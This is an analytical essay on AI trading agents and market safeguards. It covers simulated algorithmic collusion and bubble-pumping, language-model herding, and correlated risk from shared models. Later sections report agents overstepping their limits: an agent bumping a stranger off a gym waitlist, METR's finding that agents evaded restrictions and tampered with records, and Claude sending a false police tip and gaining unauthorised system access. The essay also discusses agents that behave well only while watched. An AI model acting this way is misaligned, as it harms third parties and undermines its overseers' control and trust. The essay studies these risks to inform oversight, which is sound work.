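Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) tested whether trading programs could learn to collude in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*. In their simulated market, learning programs play speculators who have information about what the asset is worth. The other participants are investors who trade at random, long-term investors who ignore news, and a market maker. The programs use reinforcement learning, trying different actions and coming to favour the profitable ones. They could not communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate, but they still learned to trade less on their information than they would have if they were competing, which raised their profits.

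Holding back is profitable because each purchase raises the price for every buyer. Suppose, in a much simpler market than the study's, that two speculators know a share is worth 12 cents more than its price, and that every 100 shares they buy raises the price they both pay by one cent.

| What the speculators do | Shares bought | Price rise | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 400 each | 8 cents | $16 each |
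| Both hold back | 300 each | 6 cents | $18 each |
| One holds back and one cheats | 300 and 450 | 7.5 cents | $13.50 and $20.25 |

If both traders buy 400 shares each, neither can earn more by changing its own order. Both would earn more if each bought 300, but then either could increase its own profit by buying more. Other investors lose out when the two buy only 300 each, because the price then reflects half of the good news instead of two-thirds.

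A price-trigger strategy can remove the incentive to cheat. The speculators can't see each other's orders, but they can see the price. If it rises by 7.5 cents instead of 6, one of them has probably cheated, and the other goes back to competing for a while. Cheating gains $2.25 once and then costs $2 in each round of competition, so two rounds make it unprofitable. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) reports that the programs learned strategies of this kind when there was little random trading. When there is a lot, the speculators can't tell from a difference of 1.5 cents whether anyone cheated.

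However, the programs also earned collusive profits when random trading was heavy, because of a bias in how they learn. They use Q-learning, in which a program keeps a table with an estimated value for each action in each situation. Leaving out the value of future rounds, it updates the table after each trade like this:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × latest profit

Here α (alpha) is the weight on new experience. Suppose α is 0.1, and the program values an aggressive order at $16 and a cautious one at $15. It tries an aggressive order, which happens to lose $24. The estimate for aggressive orders falls to 0.9 × 16 − 0.1 × 24, or $12, so the program switches to cautious orders. It still tries other actions at random, but less and less often as training goes on, so it may never correct the low estimate. Errors from good luck tend to last less long, because the program keeps using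 an action it overrates, and later results bring the estimate back down. Profits vary most for aggressive orders, so the program is more likely to abandon them by mistake.

Goldstein calls the price-trigger case "artificial intelligence" and the learning bias "artificial stupidity". The programs did not collude when there was a moderate amount of random trading. When they did collude, through either mechanism, the market became less liquid and prices became less informative.

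Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, and that the researchers themselves say there was none. This objection is fair for the learning bias, where each program has learned the wrong lesson from bad luck. It is less convincing for price triggers, where programs give up immediate profit to avoid later retaliation, much as cartel members do. The choice of word matters in practice because, according to Goldstein, regulators have traditionally looked for evidence of communication or intent, and these programs produce neither.

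A bigger doubt is whether real programs would have time to learn this. In similar experiments on shop prices, Q-learning programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle on a strategy. 500,000 rounds would take about 21 trading days at one round a second, but almost 2,000 years at one round a day, and the market would change beyond recognition long before then. If this kind of collusion happens at all, I expect it first in fast trading. Firms could use methods that learn from less data or train their programs in a simulator, but the simulator would need a good guess at how rivals' programs behave.

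### Pumping up a price together

Basic Q-learning only reacts to past results. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes simulations in which speculators also have a planning module, which lets them anticipate how today's trades will affect later prices. The simulated market includes positive-feedback investors, who buy because the price has been rising and sell because it has been falling, and arbitrageurs, who trade against mispricing but have limited means to do so.

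Suppose good news raises the value of a share from $100 to $105. The speculators buy together and push the price to $108. The positive-feedback investors see the rise and buy too, pushing the price to $112. The speculators then sell to them as the price falls back to $105. If the speculators paid $104 on average and sold at $109, they make $5 a share, and the investors who bought from them lose $4 a share.

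This is harder to sustain than ordinary collusion. Once the price is at $112, each speculator would rather sell everything at once than sell gradually alongside the others. Punishment is also weak if someone cheats before a large bubble has formed. The planning programs still learned to coordinate without communicating, using a more elaborate version of the price trigger. When positive-feedback trading was strong, they created and exploited bubbles, which made the market much more fragile. Goldstein notes that the programs without planning behaved differently in this market.

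The scheme depends on a steady supply of investors who chase prices, but real investors may stop after repeated losses or run out of money. The programs also don't always learn to destabilise a market. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) summarises a related study by Dou and others in which learning arbitrageurs received noisy signals about a bubble. In some conditions they learned to ride the bubble together, while in others they failed to coordinate and prices became steadier.

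The planning programs are the clearest departure from 2010 because no one wrote a rule telling them to inflate a price. A reviewer who read their instructions would find only an order to make money. When US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao over his fake sell orders, they could point to a person who had set out to deceive other traders. No person in these simulations set out to deceive anyone, although the investors who bought at the top would have lost just as much as if someone had.

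### Herding in language models and in people

Reinforcement-learning programs are small and specialised, whereas most general AI agents run on large language models. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) had language models repeat a 2009 experiment by Cipriani and Guarino in which 32 finance professionals traded an asset one after another. Each trader received a private clue about the asset's value and could see the earlier trades. Herding here means ignoring one's clue to follow the other traders.

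Whether herding makes sense depends on how quickly the price reflects other traders' clues. Suppose an asset is equally likely to be worth 0 or 100, and clues are right 70% of the time. The first trader gets a good clue, values the asset at 70 and buys. If the market maker understands this, the price rises to 70. A second trader who gets a bad clue now has one good clue and one bad one, values the asset at 50 and should sell. When the price adjusts this way, traders are always right to follow their own clues.

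But if the market maker isn't sure that the traders know anything, it might raise the price only to 56 after two purchases. A third trader with a bad clue can infer from those purchases that the first two traders had good clues, so the asset is still worth 70 on average, and buying is the better choice. The original experiment included both kinds of market.

Hansen and Lee used four models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Nova Pro, and averaged their answers:

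| | Finance professionals | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that followed the private clue | 46–51% | 61–97% |
| Decisions that ignored the clue because of earlier trades | about 20% | 0–9% |

When the models did ignore their clues, they traded against the trend. Their written explanations showed that they often relied too heavily on their own clue even when earlier trades contained useful information. After Hansen and Lee gave them extra guidance on maximising profit, the models followed the crowd more often when it was profitable, but they were still reluctant to do so.

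The result depended on the colours of the clues, which were neutral in the original test. When green stood for a probable high value and red for a low one, the models did about as well as before. When the researchers swapped the two colours, the models gave very few rational answers. Since this is an average over four models from three companies, most of them must have made the same mistake. In a live market, a mistake shared by several companies' models could make many agents trade in the wrong direction at once, even if none of them reacts to the others.

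Language models have also traded fairly steadily in other experiments. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found that they rely more on an asset's underlying value than people do and don't produce the large bubbles that human traders create in the laboratory. But in *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), Ouyang and Sui found human-like biases in language models trading in a simulated auction, and made bubbles much larger or smaller by changing the prompts. A bank's choice of prompt may therefore affect how its agent trades as much as its choice of model does.

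*Ex Machina* compares language models with Q-learning programs in a simulated run on a mutual fund. Investors who withdraw early can pass the cost of hurried asset sales on to those who stay, so each has more reason to withdraw if others do. The Q-learning investors moved together but tended to withdraw too early, which made the fund more fragile. The language models stayed closer to what economic theory recommends, but they held different beliefs about what others would do, so they coordinated less well. An interview published by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025) describes a trade-off in which language models are safer for stability but make group behaviour harder to predict.

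These results give some reason for optimism about language models, though the models Hansen and Lee tested are now well behind the best. They say they did not try to model a realistic market and left the effects of many firms relying on similar models for others to study.

### Different agents, one model

Traders in the herding experiment got separate clues, but in real markets a hundred agents at a hundred firms might read the same news feed and interpret it with the same language model. Even if each agent followed its own information, as the well-behaved models did in the laboratory, they might all sell.

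A little correlation goes a long way. If n agents place orders of typical size s, and the correlation between any two agents' orders is ρ (rho), their combined order has a typical size of

s × √(n × (1 + (n − 1)ρ))

Suppose each of 100 agents typically buys or sells 1,000 shares. If their choices are independent, most of the orders cancel out, and the combined order is typically 10,000 shares. If their choices have a correlation of 0.1, it is about 33,000. With four times as many agents, the combined order doubles if their choices are independent, but nearly quadruples, to about 128,000 shares, if the correlation is 0.1. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (Meng and Chen, 2026) similarly presents a model in which risk to the whole financial system grows faster than the use of AI when the agents' signals are correlated.

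Agents also react to the price changes they cause. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, by Hammond and colleagues (2025), uses the term "destabilising dynamics" for problems that can arise when AI systems keep adapting to one another. These include feedback loops and phase transitions, where a phase transition is a sudden, large change in behaviour caused by a small change in conditions. Both could be worse if the agents share the same underlying model.

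In a simple example, 100 agents each sell once the price has fallen by a certain amount, and each sale lowers the price by another 0.05%. If the agents use a variety of models, their selling thresholds might be spread evenly between 0% and 10%. Bad news that lowers the price by 1% then causes a total fall of 2%, because each round of selling sets off another round half its size. Bad news that lowers it by 2% causes a total fall of 4%.

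If the agents share one model that sells when the price has fallen 2%, the first piece of news triggers no sales, and the price falls by 1%. The second makes all 100 agents sell, and the price falls by 7%. The shared-model market therefore falls less than the varied one after mildly bad news, but much more after worse news. A regulator who tested both markets only with small shocks would wrongly conclude that the shared-model market is safer.

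Something like this has happened without AI. Aldridge and Krawciw recount that in August 2007, one or more large funds trading on mathematical models had to sell quickly. The sales moved prices against many similar funds, which lost money although they had no formal connection to the sellers. Aldridge and Krawciw also ran a crowding simulation with two agents, in which the risk of both suffering large losses at once rose from 39.2% to 79.3%. They generated the data themselves and run businesses in this field, so the figures illustrate the mechanism and don't estimate the danger in any real market.

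Shared models also create a risk that can arise without any action by a trader. If a supplier updates a model that many firms use, their agents could all change behaviour on the same day, even though every firm tested its own agent beforehand. Aldridge and Krawciw point out that such an update may not set off any alerts, because no individual part of the system is broken.

*Project Logos* (2026) may provide better evidence. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, is working with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank on a simulated market in which language-model agents manage portfolios. They plan to compare these agents with managers that follow fixed rules, under the same controlled conditions, and find out what makes their decisions more or less correlated. BIS also plans to study whether the agents amplify stress and to test ways to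 change their behaviour. The project was still under way in late November 2026 and had no published results. It covers decisions about how to divide a portfolio among assets, so its results may not apply to agents that trade within seconds.

### Warnings from the Bank of England

In May 2024, Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, gave an early warning about trading agents built on neural networks. In *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024), he said they could make markets brittle and highly correlated, and that their incentives could conflict with the public good. For example, an agent that studies order flow might learn behaviour that makes a shock worse.

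Hall argues that people reach different conclusions because they can absorb only some of the available information, and that this variety helps a market withstand shocks. AI traders may behave more alike. If firms agree on the best design for a trading model, and the model can read everything relevant, no firm has a financial reason to pay for a different one. Hall compares this with the 1990s, when firms rushed to hire mathematicians for trades similar to those of LTCM, a hedge fund whose founders included Nobel prize winners. LTCM almost collapsed in 1998. Hall called his prediction an intuition, accepted that AI traders might be as diverse as people, and said he was not seeing these problems in markets at the time.

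He gave a similar answer in October 2025, when he told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no risk to the whole system from AI in financial markets but was watching for herding, according to the reporter Les Commons in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. In a speech on 11 November 2026, "Principals and Agents", Hall warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify price swings and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). These risks closely resemble what Dou and colleagues found in their simulations. Hall's warning shows that a senior official takes them seriously, but it isn't separate evidence that they have appeared in real markets.

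The full committee published its assessment two weeks later. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) says recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control AI agents, individually and in groups, and that shared technologies and suppliers are making the financial system more interconnected. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the committee still considers the use of AI agents in systemically important functions limited. The committee wants safeguards to increase as firms give these agents more authority.

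A survey by the Bank and the FCA, published in October, supports that judgement. Among firms that answered it in full, 80% used agents to support decisions that people still controlled, 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions, 22% had given agents conditional autonomy, and only 2% had given them broad autonomy. The figures count firms across financial services, so they don't show how much trading the agents do, and one very large firm could account for more of it than dozens of small ones.

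### What a simulated market leaves out

Goldstein argues that experiments on algorithms carry over to real markets better than experiments on people, because being in a laboratory doesn't change how an algorithm behaves. This is true of a Q-learning table, but real markets differ from simulated ones. A real firm may switch off a program that has lost money for a week, a new rival may undercut a profitable cartel, and a broker's limits may block the aggressive orders that punish cheating. Any of these could stop collusion before it became established, and the simulations don't measure how often they would.

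Goldstein's argument applies less well to language models. The herding experiment dates from 2009, so its results were probably in the models' training data. A model may give the textbook answer to a problem that resembles one in that data, but behave differently when the clues are ambiguous and its owner is demanding better returns.

Simulations also contain only what their designers thought to include. A researcher modeling the US stock market on 5 May 2010 would very likely have left out stub quotes, the placeholder offers behind some of the most extreme prices in the next day's crash. A simulation with language models, a shared news feed and a realistic order book could still miss an obscure detail that turns out to matter.

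The collusion experiments show that learning agents can collude, but not how common collusion would be. Goldstein acknowledges that researchers have no data on which market participants use which algorithms. Exchange records could help fill this gap if regulators also asked firms which AI model each trading program uses. Regulators could then check whether programs that share a model buy and sell together more often than other programs given the same news. Signs of a price trigger would be harder to spot, because a firm that trades more aggressively after a price jump may be punishing a rival or just reacting to news.

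## Judging which safeguards suit general AI agents

Simulated markets test AI agents in the one setting where regulators have already built safeguards for fast programs, but most agents work elsewhere, answering e-mail, writing software and filling in forms on websites. A trading safeguard may fail in those settings if it relies on something that only markets have.

| Condition | Markets | General AI agents | What weakens without it |
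|---|---|---|---|
| Known, licensed participants | Every order comes through a licensed broker | Anyone can run one, under any number of accounts | Limits for each participant, fines and bans |
| A common venue | A few linked exchanges under one regulator | Millions of websites and private machines | Pauses for everyone, batch auctions |
| A small set of actions | Post, change or cancel an order | Almost anything a person can do on a computer | Automatic checks before each action |
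| A number that signals trouble | The price | Few shared measures | Automatic triggers for a pause |
| Actions that people can undo | Exchanges can cancel trades | Some, such as deleting a file that has a backup | Putting things right afterwards |
| Programs that do not reason about their controls | A blocked program stays blocked | A blocked agent may look for another route | Every control the agent can reach or avoid |

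### Who is acting, and where

Anyone can run an AI agent without a licence, whereas a US broker has a licence and capital to lose, and since 2017 the staff who design its trading algorithms have had to pass an exam. When one of its programs goes wrong, the exchange knows which broker to contact and the regulator can fine it.

Engineers are building some of the missing ways to identify agents. Tech Policy Press' *The internet was built for human agency* describes the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data, which includes a system for authorising access. Another standard, Agent2Agent, is meant to let agents from different suppliers find each other and work together. Websites could use such standards to identify whom an agent is acting for, much as an exchange uses the broker's name on an order. But an agent that uses an ordinary web browser can bypass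 them, and its owner can open another account.

The lack of a common venue is harder to fix, and it has caused trouble even in finance. Dealers exchange pounds for dollars on many separate platforms, and no rule pauses them all. On 7 October 2016 the pound fell 6% during early trading in Asia, according to *Selling Spirals* (Frazier, 2024). CME's safeguards paused its sterling futures while the other platforms stayed open. A 2017 BIS report concluded that the pause may have made things worse, because some dealers relied on the futures price and stopped trading without it.

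For AI agents, the nearest equivalent to an exchange is a service that a particular group of them has to use, such as a bank, a website or the company that runs their model. Each of these can pause the agents that depend on it, but none can pause an agent that runs a freely downloadable model on a private machine and works on other websites.

### What an agent can do

An exchange accepts only a few kinds of message, so a faulty trading program can send terrible orders, but it can't use that connection to e-mail the firm's customers or delete their records.

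A general agent has no such boundary unless someone builds one. *AI agent hacks gym booking system* (Sharma, 2026) describes an Australian who asked an agent to book a place in a popular morning class. The agent found a flaw that let it book classes months earlier than the gym allowed. It also removed another person from a waiting list, which its user had not asked it to do.

The four checks that a broker applies to an order would not have stopped the agent from making someone else lose a place in the queue. The price and the rate of requests were normal, the agent wanted only one place, and its user had no large sum at risk. Knight Capital lost its own money when its router failed, which gives other brokers a reason to set sensible limits. The agent's user had no such reason, because the harm fell on a stranger.

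A list of permitted actions is the better way to copy the exchange's safeguard. If the gym had offered agents a connection that its software limited to booking or cancelling a place for their own user, the agent could not have changed anyone else's booking. But a short list makes an agent much less useful for unexpected tasks, which are the reason people want general agents.

### What would sound the alarm

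Price makes a good trigger because it combines the decisions of all traders, and every exchange publishes it. Agents that book travel, edit code and answer customers have no equivalent. A company can count refunds or failed logins among its own agents, but it can't see when agents at fifty other companies start doing the same thing.

Rival firms could share totals without revealing their own figures. Frazier describes a proposal of this kind by Andrew Lo, an economist at MIT, for regulators to watch the combined behaviour of large financial institutions. A simple version works by splitting numbers up. Suppose three AI companies each count the customers whose agents are moving savings out of a certain bank today. The counts are 200, 500 and 300. Each company splits its count into three random pieces, keeps one and sends one to each of the others:

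| | Piece for A | Piece for B | Piece for C | Secret count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 900 | −400 | −300 | 200 |
| Company B | −100 | 350 | 250 | 500 |
| Company C | 150 | −250 | 400 | 300 |
| Published sum | 950 | −300 | 350 | 1,000 in total |

Each company publishes only the sum of the pieces it holds. The three sums add up to 1,000, the true total, and no company has had to disclose its own count. A regulator could set an alarm on that total. However, someone has to think of counting bank withdrawals before the run begins. Frazier also notes that no proposal of this sort has made much progress with regulators.

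### Undoing the damage

Exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades after the 2010 crash, so investors who had sold shares for a cent got them back. Many actions that general agents take are harder to reverse, and cancellation has drawbacks even in markets.

Suppose a share was at $40 before the crash. A trader bought 1,000 shares at $15 and sold them two minutes later at $30. The exchanges cancelled trades at least 60% away from the earlier price, so they cancelled the purchase, at 62.5% below that price, but let the sale stand. The trader now has to deliver 1,000 shares it doesn't own. If it buys them at $40, a $15,000 profit becomes a $10,000 loss. A trader who fears this has a good reason not to buy in the next crash, when buyers are most needed. The exchanges later set clearer thresholds in advance.

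Exchanges don't cancel trades just because a firm made a mistake. After Knight's failure in 2012, the New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks, and Knight had to bear the rest of the loss. Other traders had dealt with Knight in good faith, often at nearly normal prices.

Some trading safeguards also suit general AI agents. US share trades settle one business day after they are made, which leaves time to correct errors before money and shares change hands. Software can create similar delays. An e-mail service can hold a message for 30 seconds before sending it, and a storage service can keep deleted files for a month. But once a thief has copied a password or an employer has read a false accusation, cancelling the agent's action achieves little, so the safeguard has to come before the action.

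### Blocked programs and blocked agents

When a broker's check rejects an order, the trading program sends its next order or stops. It doesn't open an account with another broker. But a general agent that is blocked from finishing its task may look for a way around the block. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI agents in a July test had got around restrictions, worked together and tried to tamper with records of their own actions.

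Markets offer some evidence about how safeguards work against an agent that can plan around them, because the people who run trading firms plan around rules too. When China moved trading firms' servers out of the exchanges' buildings, the firms rented racks nearby, and some firms paid to avoid the delay at a Canadian exchange. These responses took weeks or months, which gave regulators time to notice them and change the rules, but an AI agent might respond within minutes.

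### Clocks and audit trails

When a safeguard fails, someone has to work out what happened. The 2010 crash lasted 36 minutes, but the official account took nearly five months, partly because nobody had a combined record of US share trading. Each exchange kept records in its own format, and customers had no common identifier across brokers. Investigators had to collect the records, convert them and line them up before they could explain the crash. Futures trading was easier to reconstruct because one exchange had recorded every E-mini trade and the accounts on both sides.

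In 2012 the SEC ordered the exchanges to build a consolidated audit trail, a database that records each order from when a broker receives it through every change, transfer, trade or cancellation. Brokers began sending it data in 2020. Each day's reports are due by 8 a.m. the next day.

Such a record can show events in the wrong order if its clocks are inaccurate. Exchanges must keep their clocks within 100 microseconds of official US time, but most brokers' clocks may be off by 50 milliseconds. For example, a broker in Chicago might place an order at exactly noon, and a broker in New Jersey might react 4 milliseconds later, the time a signal takes to travel between them. If the Chicago clock is 50 milliseconds fast and the New Jersey clock is 50 milliseconds slow, the audit trail shows the reaction 96 milliseconds before the order. Investigators who trusted those times would blame the wrong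 firm. In the European Union, high-frequency traders must meet the 100-microsecond standard themselves.

Knowing which program sent an order also helps. Germany went further than the European rules and made traders mark orders that came from an algorithm and identify the algorithm (Chesterman, 2020, *Move Fast and Break Things*). With this information, an investigator knows where to look, but not why the program acted as it did.

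An audit trail for AI agents would need less precise clocks than one for high-frequency trading. Each step by a language model takes seconds, so clocks that agree to within a tenth of a second would usually put the steps of different agents in the right order. The hard part is agreeing on what to record and linking records across companies. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), by Alan Chan and colleagues, proposed identifiers for agents, real-time monitoring and activity logs. No regulator has built a shared database of such records.

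Another difference is that Britain's financial regulator used its legal powers to obtain the London exchange's message logs, whereas METR could study OpenAI's records because OpenAI invited it in. METR also had to work with reconstructed timestamps, and its data were missing a small part of the activity. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst cases and to have broad access, including the ability to run the models involved.

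### A false tip in Philadelphia

A complete record is little help if nobody knows to look for a problem. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* disclosed that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. The models had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, worked around restrictions on data and avoided limits on one of their own tools. Anthropic said the cases it had identified had "minimal real-world impact".

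On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it reached a Philadelphia police website that collects tips about unsolved murders. It submitted a tip saying that it might have information about a case and recalled seeing someone who matched the description, but the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports Anthropic's explanation that the model's instructions barred it from logging in, opening accounts, giving personal details, buying things and sending anything destructive, but did not bar it from filling in and sending forms.

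According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police learned of the tip when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after it was submitted. They found it in their records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached an investigator. Bot Mutiny puts the delay in detecting and reporting the tip at two months and says the police called the delay "unacceptable".

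In 2010, everyone in the market knew within minutes that something had gone wrong, although explaining it took months. In Philadelphia, the police received a tip among other messages, with no sign that it came from an AI and no change in any number to alert them. Better-synchronised clocks would not have helped, because the police could not investigate an event they didn't know about.

Anthropic's earlier searches show that detection can be difficult even for a company that has its own models' transcripts. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, it disclosed three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. In August the company found a fourth case in that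 set, dating from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those, a task that would have taken one person 140 years of reading without a break at eight minutes per transcript.

The wider search found the same four cases and no others as serious. This is reassuring about break-ins, but a search designed to find break-ins may miss a false sentence in a web form. Aldridge and Krawciw recommend checking continuously whether an agent's behaviour is changing, instead of waiting for a scheduled audit. That would shorten delays like these if the check covers the right behaviour.

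### Speed as a problem for law

Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, argues that speed can make harm from AI systems "uncontainable, unstoppable, or undetectable", and takes an example of each from existing law. Information crosses borders faster than courts can act, so states struggle to contain it. Trading programs can cause damage before anyone stops them. Pricing programs can settle on high prices without their owners making an agreement that competition authorities could detect.

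He considers most of these difficulties practical, because fast systems often do things that were always legal. Divorce records were public long before the internet, but few people would go to a government office to look through them. That inconvenience protected privacy, though no law required it, until searchable databases removed it. Police tip forms are protected in a similar way, since most people won't spend an afternoon writing false tips. An agent doesn't get bored, so the form may now need a limit.

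Slowing systems down would let regulators keep tools that they designed for people. Chesterman cites a proposal to make some online sellers wait 12 hours between price changes. But he thinks slowing systems down would destroy much of their value and could not last, so he expects the law to need new institutions and some AI systems of its own. His argument is convincing for markets that depend on speed, but less so for murder tips, where an hour's delay would rarely do harm.

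His account of the 2010 crash supports a narrower conclusion than the one he draws. He emphasises that the software carried out Sarao's instructions faithfully, but Sarao's part in causing the crash is doubtful, and other programs that also followed their instructions did more to drive prices down. Prosecutors could charge Sarao, but they had nobody to charge for the combined effect of those other programs.

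### The case for carrying the controls over

The optimistic view is that trading controls will work for general agents once engineers adapt them. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) lists existing market requirements, including pre-trade limits, kill switches and full records, and recommends risk budgets, independent monitoring and traceable logs for agents that trade. Wang and Saxena add that when many agents hold the same share, an agent that breaches its loss limit should stop trading instead of selling everything, because a hundred agents selling at their limits would cause the crash that the limits were meant to prevent.

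*From Firms to Computation* (2025) praises trading oversight for working on several time scales, with circuit breakers that act in milliseconds, daily risk reviews and quarterly policy changes. It also claims that firms with transparent oversight have fewer flash crashes, but the evidence is weak because the passage it quotes in support is a proposal for closer regulation of large traders. The layered arrangement still makes sense, since each layer can catch problems that are too fast or too slow for the others.

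The history of the US stock market supports the optimists, because in May 2010 it lacked several of the six conditions. Some clients sent orders without any broker's checks, no rule paused trading in a falling share on every exchange, and regulators had no common record. Regulators added all three safeguards later. A company can do the same for its own agents by routing every action through one gateway that identifies the agent's owner, accepts only a short list of requests, counts them and holds the risky ones for an hour. An agent that pays suppliers through a single bank account already comes close to meeting the conditions. But an agent that runs errands across the web meets hardly any of them, and a gateway that made it safe would also block most of its errands.

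### Where nobody can call a timeout

A company can build a gateway for its own agents but not for a rival's, let alone an enemy's. Paul Scharre, who led the team behind the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, has long made this argument about war. In a "flash war", opposing automated weapons would respond to each other so fast that the fighting would escalate before people could control it. He wrote in Foreign Policy (2018) that markets have circuit breakers but battlefields "lack these fail-safes". More recently, he told 80,000 Hours that there is no way to call a timeout in war.

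The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law argues that armed forces could have their own circuit breakers, which would automatically restrict AI systems once a conflict passed a set level of intensity. But an army can only stop its own systems, whereas an exchange can stop all its traders at once by refusing to match orders. If one side's drones pause for a minute and the other side's don't, the side that paused is undefended for that minute, so each side has a reason to switch the safeguard off before a crisis. An agreement would help only if each side could check that the other was keeping to it. Scharre still counts circuit breakers among the measures he considers vital, according to a summary by Rodriguez, who interviewed him.

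Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, sees a similar gap in civilian life. In "We Need to Control AI Agents Now", a 2024 article in The Atlantic that he also discussed with Lawfare, he began with the 2010 crash and warned about agents that keep running after their owners have forgotten them. He suggested labelling the internet traffic that agents produce and giving agents a way to wind down. The second idea is especially useful where agents share no common venue. If an agent's access expires after a day unless someone renews it, a forgotten agent loses access without anyone having to find it.

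Schneier on Security's *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* extends the worry well beyond finance, to millions of agents that each do exactly what they should but together cause a cascade. Expiry dates don't address this risk. A bank could still protect itself by limiting withdrawals, and an airline by limiting bookings, but each would be acting alone, as the New York Stock Exchange was in 2010 when it slowed trading and orders went elsewhere.

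### Agents that plan around limits

Some of the people most worried about AI agents think the comparison with trading makes the agents look too safe. No program in 2010 tried to trade through the five-second pause or hide its orders from the exchange. Bostrom worries about systems that understand what their designers wanted and pursue something else. Such a system could behave well while people watched and wait for a chance to act, so a long record of good behaviour would be weak evidence of safety.

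Current agents show a milder version of this. Fortune reports that Anthropic groups most of the behaviour it disclosed in October under "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't finish a task, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. An agent can do this just by trying too hard, without having a hidden goal.

How well a safeguard works depends heavily on where it is enforced. A spending limit enforced by a bank is no weaker when the agent understands it, unless the agent can use another account or persuade an employee to raise the limit. A pause is less secure because it also gives a fast-thinking agent time to plan.

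The known incidents show that agents sometimes get round restrictions, but not how often. Four break-ins among 481 million transcripts is a misleadingly low rate, because most of those transcripts showed no sign of internet access and so gave the model no opportunity to break into anyone's systems. A useful rate would count only cases where an agent met a restriction and had a way round it.

### Slow agents and slow institutions

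There is also a good argument that the comparison exaggerates the danger. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change society gradually because organisations adopt new technology slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Wang and Saxena found that one trading system built on language models took over four minutes to reach a decision. The steep part of the 2010 fall lasted four and a half minutes, so that system would have had time for only one decision.

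Many harmful acts also need steps that software can't speed up. A factory has to make the part, a lorry has to deliver it and a bank may require a signature. According to Rodriguez's summary, Scharre expects AI to spread fastest and most dangerously in cyberwarfare, which already moves at machine speed, while logistics hold back physical war. The Philadelphia tip did no known harm because there was a spam filter between the form and the detectives. On this view, money spent on safeguards designed for microseconds would often do more good if spent on ordinary checks.

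The argument is right about how quickly a single agent reacts today. It is weaker when an agent can write a fast program to act for it, and it largely leaves out the number of agents. A thousand agents that each take one step every ten seconds produce 100 actions a second, or about 8.6 million a day. If checking an action takes ten seconds, one reviewer can check 2,880 in an eight-hour shift, so checking a day's actions would take about 3,000 reviewers. An automated check such as a spam filter could handle that volume, but the kind of human review detectives use for tips could not.
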